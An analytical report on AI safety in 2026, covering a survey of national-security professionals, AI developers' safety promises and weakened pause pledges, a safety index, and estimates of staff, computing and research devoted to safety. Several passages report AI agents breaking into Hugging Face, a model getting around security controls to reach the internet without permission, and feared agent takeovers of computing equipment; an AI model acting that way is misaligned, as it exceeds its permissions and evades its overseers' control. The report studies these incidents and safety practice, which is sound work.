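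Respondents to IST's survey were unusually interested in AI, and 85% worked on its risks or opportunities in their jobs. IST sent 350 invitations through professional contacts and asked participants to suggest others, so this was a convenience sample rather than a random one. The results reflect the views of experienced people who think about AI and security, and an ordinary intelligence analyst or logistics officer might answer very differently.

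The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, funded the work. But the Forecasting Research Institute helped design the survey, and several results do little to support such a campaign.

Respondents ranked their top three AI threats to American national security. In their top three, 72% included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation. Security flaws in AI systems and people gradually handing over decisions to AI were each chosen by 39%. Everyone saw the options in the same order, which may have favored those near the top of the list, but probably not enough to explain misuse's 21-point lead.

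Forty percent of respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10 million people before 2050, according to *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey. About a quarter gave at least a 10% chance. Respondents thought extinction was much less likely, and a majority put the chance of it within 50 years below 1%.

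Their estimates for loss of control were far higher. The median probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Respondents evidently did not equate losing control with mass death. The press release wrongly presents the median probability as a share of respondents, saying that "33% expected that scenario". At the launch event, the lead author said respondents were "very confident" that AI would escape human control, but a median of 33% suggests they doubted it.

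The most quoted result needs even more care. IST asked respondents to estimate the catastrophic risk and to say how much of it society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership. The press release reports that 61% put the risk at or above their own limit, but only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a definite answer to both questions. The 61% is therefore 34 people, fewer than a third of all respondents. Even if the 56 had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about 13 points, so the true share could be below half.

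Respondents chose ranges, not exact numbers, and the 16% of the 56 who put the risk "at" their limit chose the same range for both. This group could include people who put the risk below their limit, such as someone who estimated 2% and would accept 4%. Only 45% chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit. The result is still striking, because it shows that many people with long careers in national security think their country is running a greater risk than it should, but it doesn't show that most of them think so.

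Almost all respondents (96%) said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 56% wanted a ban on weapons that kill without human authorisation. Of the 42 who answered a separate section on cybersecurity, 93% favoured mandatory regulation of AI's cyber risks, but they disagreed on its form. Cybersecurity Dive reports that about a quarter wanted federal requirements across all sectors, 31% wanted rules for each sector and 36% wanted a mixture. Only 10% of the full sample would prioritise developing AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what frontier developers are trying to build.

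The survey closed on July 15, 2026, six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The lead author expects that the summer's incidents would have influenced the answers. They probably would have raised the estimates for loss of control, but they barely changed public opinion, and these respondents already thought such events were possible.

### Less worried, worried about different things, or silent

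Officials and security professionals generally do not seem less worried about AI than the public. Local officials turned against AI in 2023, as the public did, and about two in five security professionals saw at least a 5% chance of an enormous catastrophe. Security professionals may be less worried about extinction, however. In polls from 2026, between a quarter and a third of Americans called extinction likely or saw a high risk of it, whereas most of the security professionals put the chance below 1%. The questions differ too much for a precise comparison, but the gap is large.

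There is better evidence that security professionals are less willing to slow down. IST asked them to place themselves between speed and safety in AI development, and 32% leaned towards safety or strongly prioritised it, 29% favoured speed, and 38% chose a balance. The report describes this as slightly skewed towards caution, but in a group this small the difference is about three people. When pollsters made the public choose, between 73% and 80% preferred caution. Those polls offered no middle option, which inflates the figure. Yet even if every security professional who chose "balanced" had picked safety instead, the total would have been only

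32% + 38% = 70%.

People who worry about AI are probably overrepresented in the sample, so the true figure for the profession may be lower. This is also only one small survey, and its result may not apply to officials outside national security, who were also scarce among the high-status respondents in the seven-country experiment.

It is harder to judge whether officials and the public worry about different things, because researchers gave them different lists of concerns. IST asked about threats to national security, so job losses and children's online safety were unlikely to come up. The two groups mostly agree on the topics that both considered. Local officials and the public both worry about privacy, and security professionals put misuse by people ahead of humans losing control of AI, as Americans did in Quinnipiac's September poll.

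Of the 25 specialists who answered IST's questions on chemical and biological weapons, 70% expected AI to raise the risk of bioweapons meaningfully within three years. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said at the launch event that this was more agreement than she usually hears from people who build biological AI models or have worked in laboratories. This may reflect a real difference between professions, but 25 people are too few to establish one.

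The idea that officials are worried but silent is plausible but has the weakest support. IST said in a press release that the strong support for mandatory rules in its anonymous survey has not led to broad public calls for them. Respondents' views also contrast with those of the Pentagon, whose January 2026 strategy states that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". But the survey is confidential, so nobody outside IST can compare respondents' answers with their public statements, and some may have spoken out already. The 151 members of Congress without substantial quotes on AI may be hiding their fears, or may not think about AI much.

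Lack of knowledge explains at least some of the silence, since legislators have good reason not to repeat a warning if they are unsure it is true. The evidence for this explanation is more consistent. Most local officials felt poorly informed in 2022 and 2023, as did most MPs in 2023, and ControlAI found the same problem two years later. IST's respondents complained that senior officials lack technical expertise and that the government depends on AI companies to tell it what their systems can do.

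## What AI developers say about safety and what they have promised

The large American AI developers all say safety matters, but they rank it differently among their aims. Anthropic comes closest to treating it as the reason the company exists. In a self-description quoted by the legal-affairs site Lawfare, Anthropic says AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and calls its decision to build it "a calculated bet". The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders.

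In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects that when Anthropic adopts a safer practice, job candidates and customers will reward the company and rivals will copy the practice to keep up. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He concedes that this "Race to the Top" works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

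OpenAI's stated mission is for artificial general intelligence to benefit all of humanity, so safety is a condition of success rather than the aim itself. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company promised to act as if the risks were existential. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in an essay on November 30, 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than give up human control of the future to get it.

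Google DeepMind says that its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, emphasize other goals. Meta promises "personal superintelligence" for everyone, and xAI aims to understand the universe. All five companies have nevertheless published safety frameworks, which describe how the companies will test for dangerous capabilities and respond if they find any.

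### Which promises outsiders can check

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others.

| Kind of promise | Example | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| General aim | OpenAI would rather not build superintelligence than give up human control | A test of when people have lost control |
| Condition for training or release | Under its 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model with "critical" risks that it could not reduce | The company's test results, and clear thresholds |
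| Share of resources | OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of its computing power | Records of computing use, and an agreed way to count it |
| Access for outsiders | Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company | The evaluators' own account |

How strict a condition for release is depends on the threshold and on who decides whether a model has crossed it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies, found weaknesses in both. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's own Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. The index's reviewers found no procedure at xAI that links crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

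A safety commitment can include a numerical threshold and still be lenient. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it would release a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. Outsiders could easily check whether a model met this threshold, but one that lied 49% of the time would pass.

Some conditions also depend on what rivals do. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote the same year that its measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. An outsider would therefore also have to judge competitors' safeguards to know whether either company had broken its commitments.

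The promise to give outsiders access is the most useful, because it makes the others easier to check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI made the same commitment shortly afterwards.

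Both companies have since given evaluators access, but the blogger Zvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators get less access than an employee would, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Even limited access can produce information that a company might not have volunteered. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It then estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI.

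### Two promises that did not last

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

The promise covered a fifth of a fixed stock of processors, so its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI bought more. If the company's computing power grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be 2% of the new total. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more processors. One of these people said the company never explained whether the computing power would come evenly over the four years or mostly towards the end.

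By then OpenAI had dissolved the team, less than a year into its planned four years, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research, and Altman acknowledged that the company had a lot more to do. These responses did not explain what happened to the promised 20%. OpenAI could still have given the researchers' work that amount after moving them, but outsiders had no records to check whether it did.

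In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not put in place the safeguards the policy required for them. It dropped this pledge in the third version, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The AI policy newsletter Transformer and the news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

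Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping the company's training while its competitors carried on would not help anyone. His argument is reasonable, because if Anthropic stops and a less careful company trains an equally powerful model two months later, the world gains two months and loses a careful developer's influence. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 as well, and the pledge was valuable because it was supposed to hold under competitive pressure. The new policy would never require a company in a close race to pause, only one with a large lead, which can pause without falling behind.

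Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause if safeguards were missing. Amodei's replacement is much looser, because a pause would depend on the company's own opinion. He writes that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely and would stop "if we ever came to believe differently". Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he is confident or how Anthropic would discover that he was wrong.

According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the index's reviewers, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the institute's finding, since a company can withdraw a promise to pause without planning to release a system it knows is dangerous.

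### From calls to slow down to delayed training

By early summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause AI development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. No company offered to stop first, and the Future of Life Institute points out that this support depended on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

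Some of the companies' own staff added to the pressure in July by signing the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. Amodei repeated the phrase in September when he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly.

His first reason was that AI was increasingly speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could attack targets nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

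In 2023, Amodei thought slowing down made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. But he wanted companies to take time over safeguards, not to halt training. He proposed three steps: letting evaluators in, shared limits among companies in democratic countries, and an international agreement. Anthropic took on only the first of these alone.

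Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed the essay, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, but some committed to more than others. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", which set out no specific policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes. Altman gave more detail. Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports him saying that older safety frameworks had focused on finished models, and that OpenAI now also wrote a "safety case", a documented argument that a system's risks are acceptable, before certain large training runs.

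In September, OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Brockman said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security after the Hugging Face incident (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*). According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 because of concerns its own researchers had raised, and said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour.

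OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October but shelved it. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by November 19, according to Zvi in *AI #195*, so OpenAI's customers waited at most seven weeks longer for a new flagship model.

Companies released other models throughout the autumn. Anthropic released two smaller models within ten days of each other, and The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that leading companies were still releasing advanced models despite their calls to slow down. Releasing a cheap small model does not break a promise to slow frontier development, because the model isn't at the frontier. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, is a better example for critics because the company presumably did much of the training after Amodei's essay or shortly before it.

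On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment with human values, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The Associated Press adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

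Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

OpenAI's essay, published later the same day, proposed shared rules rather than a new delay. Developers would limit how far superintelligence can surpass people, and would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The company suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next words the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

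(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower one. Perplexity results are hard to dispute once everyone uses the same text. But later training can make a model much better at carrying out tasks, including harmful ones, without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that the company also promised to publish its perplexity results over time and has begun to do so.

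### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute tries to put all of this on a common scale in its index. For the latest edition, from July 2026, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators for each of nine companies. The indicators fall into six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance (such as whistleblower protection), and "existential safety", which covers plans and research for keeping control of very advanced AI. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

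| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |

Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, received a D-, while China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. Anthropic leads mainly because it is more open and better governed. On existential safety, the area closest to AI safety in the narrow sense, it received the same poor grade as OpenAI.

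Small differences between the grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its score was 0.02 points below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If one of the seven reviewers had graded it one step higher in every area (for example, B- instead of C+), its average would have risen by about 0.04 and it would have kept its C+. The gap between the top three companies and xAI is far too large to be explained by one reviewer grading slightly differently.

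The index measures openness as well as safety. The reviewers rely mostly on public information and on a survey that four of the nine companies, including xAI, did not answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company that does good safety work but doesn't disclose it would therefore get a low grade. Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, told AFP that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

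The institute is also a campaign group, and two of its 37 indicators are whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Two indicators are too few to explain why no company did better than a C+. The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed or a few harsh graders lowered the averages.

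The July edition uses evidence up to June 3, 2026, so it covers the weakened pause pledges but not the break-ins, the autumn pauses or Anthropic's delay.

### Costly commitments or good positioning

Critics called the informal September agreement among AI companies a cartel, according to International Business Times. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit itself. The suspicion makes economic sense because Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it went public in November, can afford audits, risk reports and embedded evaluators more easily than a small challenger can. A shared limit on the pace of AI development could also protect whichever companies were ahead when it took effect. OpenAI is open about its commercial interest, arguing that shared standards would keep more cautious companies from falling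 behind.

Some of what Anthropic asks for fits poorly with the view that it wants rules for its own protection. A company with that aim would probably prefer a single federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says that obeying AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. A limit on the most capable models would also restrict the leading developers first and give their competitors time to catch up.

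Brockman's political donations don't fit either reading well. Hashim and Irwin report that he was one of the main early funders of Leading the Future, a political fund launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. If he saw regulation as protection from smaller competitors, he had little reason to pay to prevent it. But the donation is also hard to reconcile with an essay, published under his name a year later, that calls for limits on superintelligence. He may have changed his mind after the summer's break-ins, or he may prefer standards that the companies help to write.

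Both readings can be partly true, since a rule can protect the public and large companies at once. Better evidence that a company prioritizes safety is what it gives up before it knows whether its rivals will do the same. OpenAI's September pause is an example, and the company says the pause set it back against competitors. But OpenAI had just lost control of its models, so it also had legal and practical reasons to stop.

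Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence because no incident forced it. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over the nearest rival, and about an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over a Chinese competitor.

These figures are based on the assumptions that Anthropic would otherwise have started pretraining in November and that its other capability work slowed as well. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computing power to the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that announcing a fake delay so publicly would be reckless, because an employee could expose it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement,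 which suggests investors did not expect much harm, although other news may have contributed to the rise.

The autumn's actions show that OpenAI and Anthropic will give up weeks of progress for safety, but not that either would accept falling behind its competitors. Musk's endorsement did not commit xAI to anything. It would be most informative if Anthropic found in January that its safeguards were still not good enough and kept waiting while its competitors trained their next models.

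## How much staff, computing power and research developers give to safety

The few available figures suggest that frontier developers give safety a small share of their resources. It gets roughly 3% of the staff at four companies and about 6% of the research computing at one of them. Both figures are rough and would change a lot under a different definition of safety work. They also predate the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic began moving more than a hundred extra people to safety and security projects.

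### Counting the people

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to say how many of their people work on safety, so the Bloomberg columnist Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to estimate the number. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages. In March 2026 it identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at the four companies, according to Olson's column, which Mint republished. Glass.ai estimated that the companies had more than 11,000 employees in total, so safety staff made up at most 3.4%. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373.

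Olson accepts that the search probably missed some people. Those with titles like "member of technical staff" who never describe their work online are hard to find this way. Glass.ai tried to compensate by including people with such generic titles who might work on safety, outsiders who look for bugs in return for rewards, and safety fellows on temporary contracts. It also defined safety broadly, counting people who try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis. If Glass.ai found only half the relevant staff, the true share would be 6.8%. It would have had to miss two out of every three for the share to reach 10%.

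The 11,000 employees presumably include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters as well as engineers. If 40% of the employees did technical work, the 373 people would be about 8.5% of the technical staff.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimate was too low, but none offered a better one. Anthropic said that all its key teams worked on safety and that 119 was far too few. xAI didn't reply. Olson takes the secrecy as a sign that safety might not be the priority the companies claim. That is possible, but these companies are secretive about most things, including how they train their models. Still, a company with an impressive figure would have had an obvious reason to publish it.

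Even an accurate headcount would be a poor measure of what the staff achieve. Olson notes that about a dozen people at DeepMind, out of a workforce of about 4,000, did most of the protein-folding work that led to a Nobel Prize, and that one person was the main author of the 84-page moral guidelines for Anthropic's Claude models. Olson presents these as examples of how few people work on the projects that bring a company praise. They also suggest that a small team can do important work if it has what it needs.

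AI researchers need computing power more than anything else. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI must apply to top executives for computing "credits" before they can start a project. People close to the company said that researchers outside its language-model work often got nothing, or too little to test their ideas. The superalignment team had similar trouble getting computing power, and a headcount would not show either problem.

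Headcounts will probably become less informative as AI systems do more of the research. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 3.1 workdays by AI agents for every human workday, according to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. A safety team of 20 people who direct many agents might get more done than a team of 60 without agents. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the capital share of spending on AI research, which is roughly the fraction spent on equipment such as computers rather than people. A staff count captures less of a company's effort as that share rises.

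### The people Anthropic moved

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by the end of November 2026, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The first group came mainly from pretraining, reinforcement learning (a later stage, in which a model learns from rewards) and inference (running finished models). The second group includes some of the company's senior technical leaders.

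Glass.ai's March count of 119 safety staff at Anthropic isn't a reliable baseline for measuring these moves, which appear to have more than doubled that number. Glass.ai probably missed people, and Anthropic may have hired others since. Some of the new projects also involve securing Anthropic's own computer systems, where it has found and fixed more than 18,000 problems, and Glass.ai may not have counted the engineers who do that kind of work.

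The moves probably took less away from Anthropic's capability work than they would have at another time, because some of its engineers presumably had less to do during the delay to pretraining. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using the extra six weeks to make the moves, so the delay and the reassignments are partly the same sacrifice. We will learn more from how many of these people still work on safety once pretraining has started.

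### What Anthropic's 6% covers

Anthropic estimated that safety work took 6% of its research computing in one week, July 13 to 20, 2026. This work included alignment, evaluation and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Safety's share was 12% for research carried out by AI agents, so it must have been below 6% for the rest. If agents had used a quarter of all research computing, for example, safety's share of the rest would have been 4%.

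Some news reports changed the meaning of these numbers. Ghaffary wrote that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's "computing resources" went to safety monitoring, which sounds like a share of all the company's computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) took the 12% to be the share of research computing that AI-driven research used for any purpose. EconoTimes is probably wrong, because Reuters, Infobae and Business Today all report the 12% as the share of AI-driven research computing that went to safety.

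A share of research computing is larger than the same work's share of all computing, because companies also use processors to answer their customers' requests. Suppose a company uses 60% of its processors for research and 40% for customers. If safety gets 6% of the research computing, its share of the total is

0.06 × 0.60 = 0.036,

or 3.6%. If research took only 30% of the processors, the result would be 1.8%. These splits are made up, and the real ones differ between companies and over time. At OpenAI, chief research officer Mark Chen told the Irish Times that long-term, foundational research accounts for most of the company's computing power and investment. If that is right, a given share of OpenAI's research computing would be worth more than half as much when expressed as a share of the total.

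Which share is more useful depends on the question. Safety's share of research computing shows how a company divides its research between safety and capability. If the company halved the computing power for both kinds of research and used the rest to serve paying customers, that share would stay the same, but safety's share of all computing would fall by half.

The choice of week also matters, because a company doesn't train its largest models at a constant rate. Research computing includes the final training run of each released model, but also small experiments, the production of artificial training data, and models that never reach the public. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only about 10% of it on final training runs. The share used by these runs could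 be far higher in some weeks and almost zero in others.

Say that in an ordinary week a company uses 100 units of research computing, of which 6 go to safety and 30 to pretraining a large model. If it postpones the pretraining and lets customers use those processors, the safety share rises to

6 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.086,

or 8.6%, without a single extra safety experiment. Anthropic's postponement could have had such an effect this autumn. A higher share in the company's next report would therefore be good news only if the amount of computing for safety had also risen.

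The week in July that Anthropic measured ended just before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, so the 6% doesn't reflect any change in priorities that followed. Anthropic says it expects its measurements would shift if companies coordinated on the pace of development. It also wants its embedded evaluators to monitor such measurements.

Share of computing power is also a limited measure of safety work. Anthropic acknowledges that some safety research relies more on human expertise, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A researcher can spend months working out how a model might deceive its monitors while using very little computing power. Safety's published share of staff, 3.4%, is nevertheless lower than its share of computing, 6%. This is likely because the figures measure different groups. The staff figure covers every kind of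 employee at four companies, including xAI, while the computing figure covers only research at a company founded with safety as its aim.

### OpenAI's monitoring and its paused training

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety when it paused some of its frontier training in August 2026. Pausing a training run frees processors, but a company can use them for other models or for customers instead of safety research.

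OpenAI said its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it needs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. For every 100 units of computing used for monitored work, OpenAI would use another 20 for monitoring, or about 17% of the combined 120. Monitoring would take a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing if the company monitors only some of its work. Monitoring a quarter of it, for example, would add about 5% to the original total.

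This doesn't mean that OpenAI gives safety three times as much as Anthropic does. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research, while OpenAI's 20% is the running cost of a safeguard, and monitoring a model doesn't necessarily teach anyone how to build a safer one. The cost also grows with whatever OpenAI monitors. If the company doubled the amount of monitored training, it would spend twice as much on monitoring without having become any more cautious. It is a real expense nonetheless, because OpenAI could have used the same processors to train models faster. (The 20% has nothing to do with the 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023, which was for research.)

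### What financial filings can add

Publicly traded companies have to disclose information that private companies can withhold. When the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, their filings showed that they had spent $141 million and $216 million respectively on research computing over a year. Denain and Wu hoped that the listings of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX would provide similar data.

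A total for research spending would help, but it combines safety and capability. Turning it into an amount for safety takes a second number, the safety share, from the same company and period. For illustration, a company that spent $5 billion a year on research computing and gave 6% of it to safety would spend

0.06 × $5 billion = $300 million

on computing for safety research. That is more than Z.ai spent on computing for all its research. The example pairs OpenAI's spending in 2024 with Anthropic's share in 2026, so it is not an estimate for either company. It does show why a percentage alone can mislead, since a low share at a very large developer may pay for more safety research than a high share at a small one.

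The same requirement rules out most claims about the ratio of capability spending to safety spending. Olson writes that investment in safety roles looks like "a rounding error" next to the money for making AI more powerful, but Glass.ai counted people, not money. To convert its 373 people into a dollar figure, one would have to guess their pay and the cost of the processors they use, then compare the result with an equally uncertain figure for capability research. The resulting ratio would look precise but be uninformative.

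### What published research shows

Published research is easier to count than money or processors. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, all published by the end of 2025. A language model read each title and estimated how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke used these estimates to label each item as safety or not, then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

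The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell clearly at Anthropic. Finke concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it level with OpenAI.

The data in *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* are too limited to show that Anthropic has reduced its safety research. A reader of the forum version pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which the study appears to have missed. If Anthropic gradually moved its safety posts there, its measured share would fall even if its researchers wrote as much about safety as before. The samples are also small, with about six OpenAI posts for each year covered, and the uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlap or nearly do. Finke suggests that the teams behind products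 such as Claude Code may also have started to publish more, which would lower the safety share without any cut in safety work.

A more basic problem is that companies choose what to publish. Another reader argued that frontier developers rarely share the research that makes their best models more capable, because competitors could use it, while they have less reason to hide safety work. Imagine a company with 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects. If it publishes half of the safety projects and a tenth of the others, the public sees 5 safety papers and 9 capability papers, so safety makes up

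5 ÷ (5 + 9) ≈ 0.36

of the published research, although it is only 10% of the actual research. If the company then became more secretive and published only 3 of its capability projects, the figure would rise to 63%. OpenAI's increase could be partly of this kind. Google DeepMind has the opposite problem, since it also publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with its language models, and this lowers its safety share.

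Safety research has grown faster at academic conferences. A language model sorted the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted between 2019 and 2026. By its count, AI safety papers rose from 9 (0.3% of accepted papers) in 2019 to 999 (8.3%) in 2026. The 2026 figures cover only ICLR and ICML because the count was made before that year's NeurIPS.

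Safety research has grown much faster than the rest of the field, but it started from almost nothing. Over the same years, the number of non-safety papers rose from 2,692 to 10,980, an increase more than eight times as large as the increase in safety papers. The growth is also weak evidence of how much developers give to safety. Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51, together about a tenth of the total at most. Most of the growth came from researchers with no visible link to a safety organisation or funder.

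Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 are about interpretability and only 9 are about control, meaning ways to prevent harm from a model even if it is pursuing the wrong goals. Researchers may publish control work elsewhere, since a lot of safety research appears in reports and blog posts rather than at conferences.

### What counts as safety work

Much of the disagreement over these figures is about how to count work that makes a model both safer and more useful. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions accurately makes it less likely to do things nobody asked for, but also makes it a better product. Anthropic's rule is to count such work as capability work if it serves both aims equally.

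The choice of rule can affect the reported safety share more than any real difference between companies. Suppose that out of 100 units of research computing, 6 are for safety, 10 serve safety and capability equally, and 84 are for capability. Anthropic's rule, which leaves out the shared work, gives a safety share of 6%. A company that counted half of the shared work as safety would report 11%, and one that counted all of it would report 16%, although all three methods are consistent.

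Anthropic calls its figure conservative, which is true for work split evenly between safety and capabilities, but much research probably isn't split evenly. Counting a project that is 60% about safety as entirely safety work would overstate safety's share, while counting one that is 40% about safety as entirely capability work would understate it. Whether these errors cancel out depends on how many projects of each kind there are.

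It is also hard to decide whether security counts as safety work. Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters that make it harder to steal its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Protecting the weights prevents serious harm, because a thief could remove the model's safeguards. It also protects the company's most valuable property, and Mathur reports that Anthropic plans similar environments to guard its "algorithmic secrets". Any technology company would pay for some of this. Security has a stronger claim to count as safety when the aim is to contain the company's own models, as it was after the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere.

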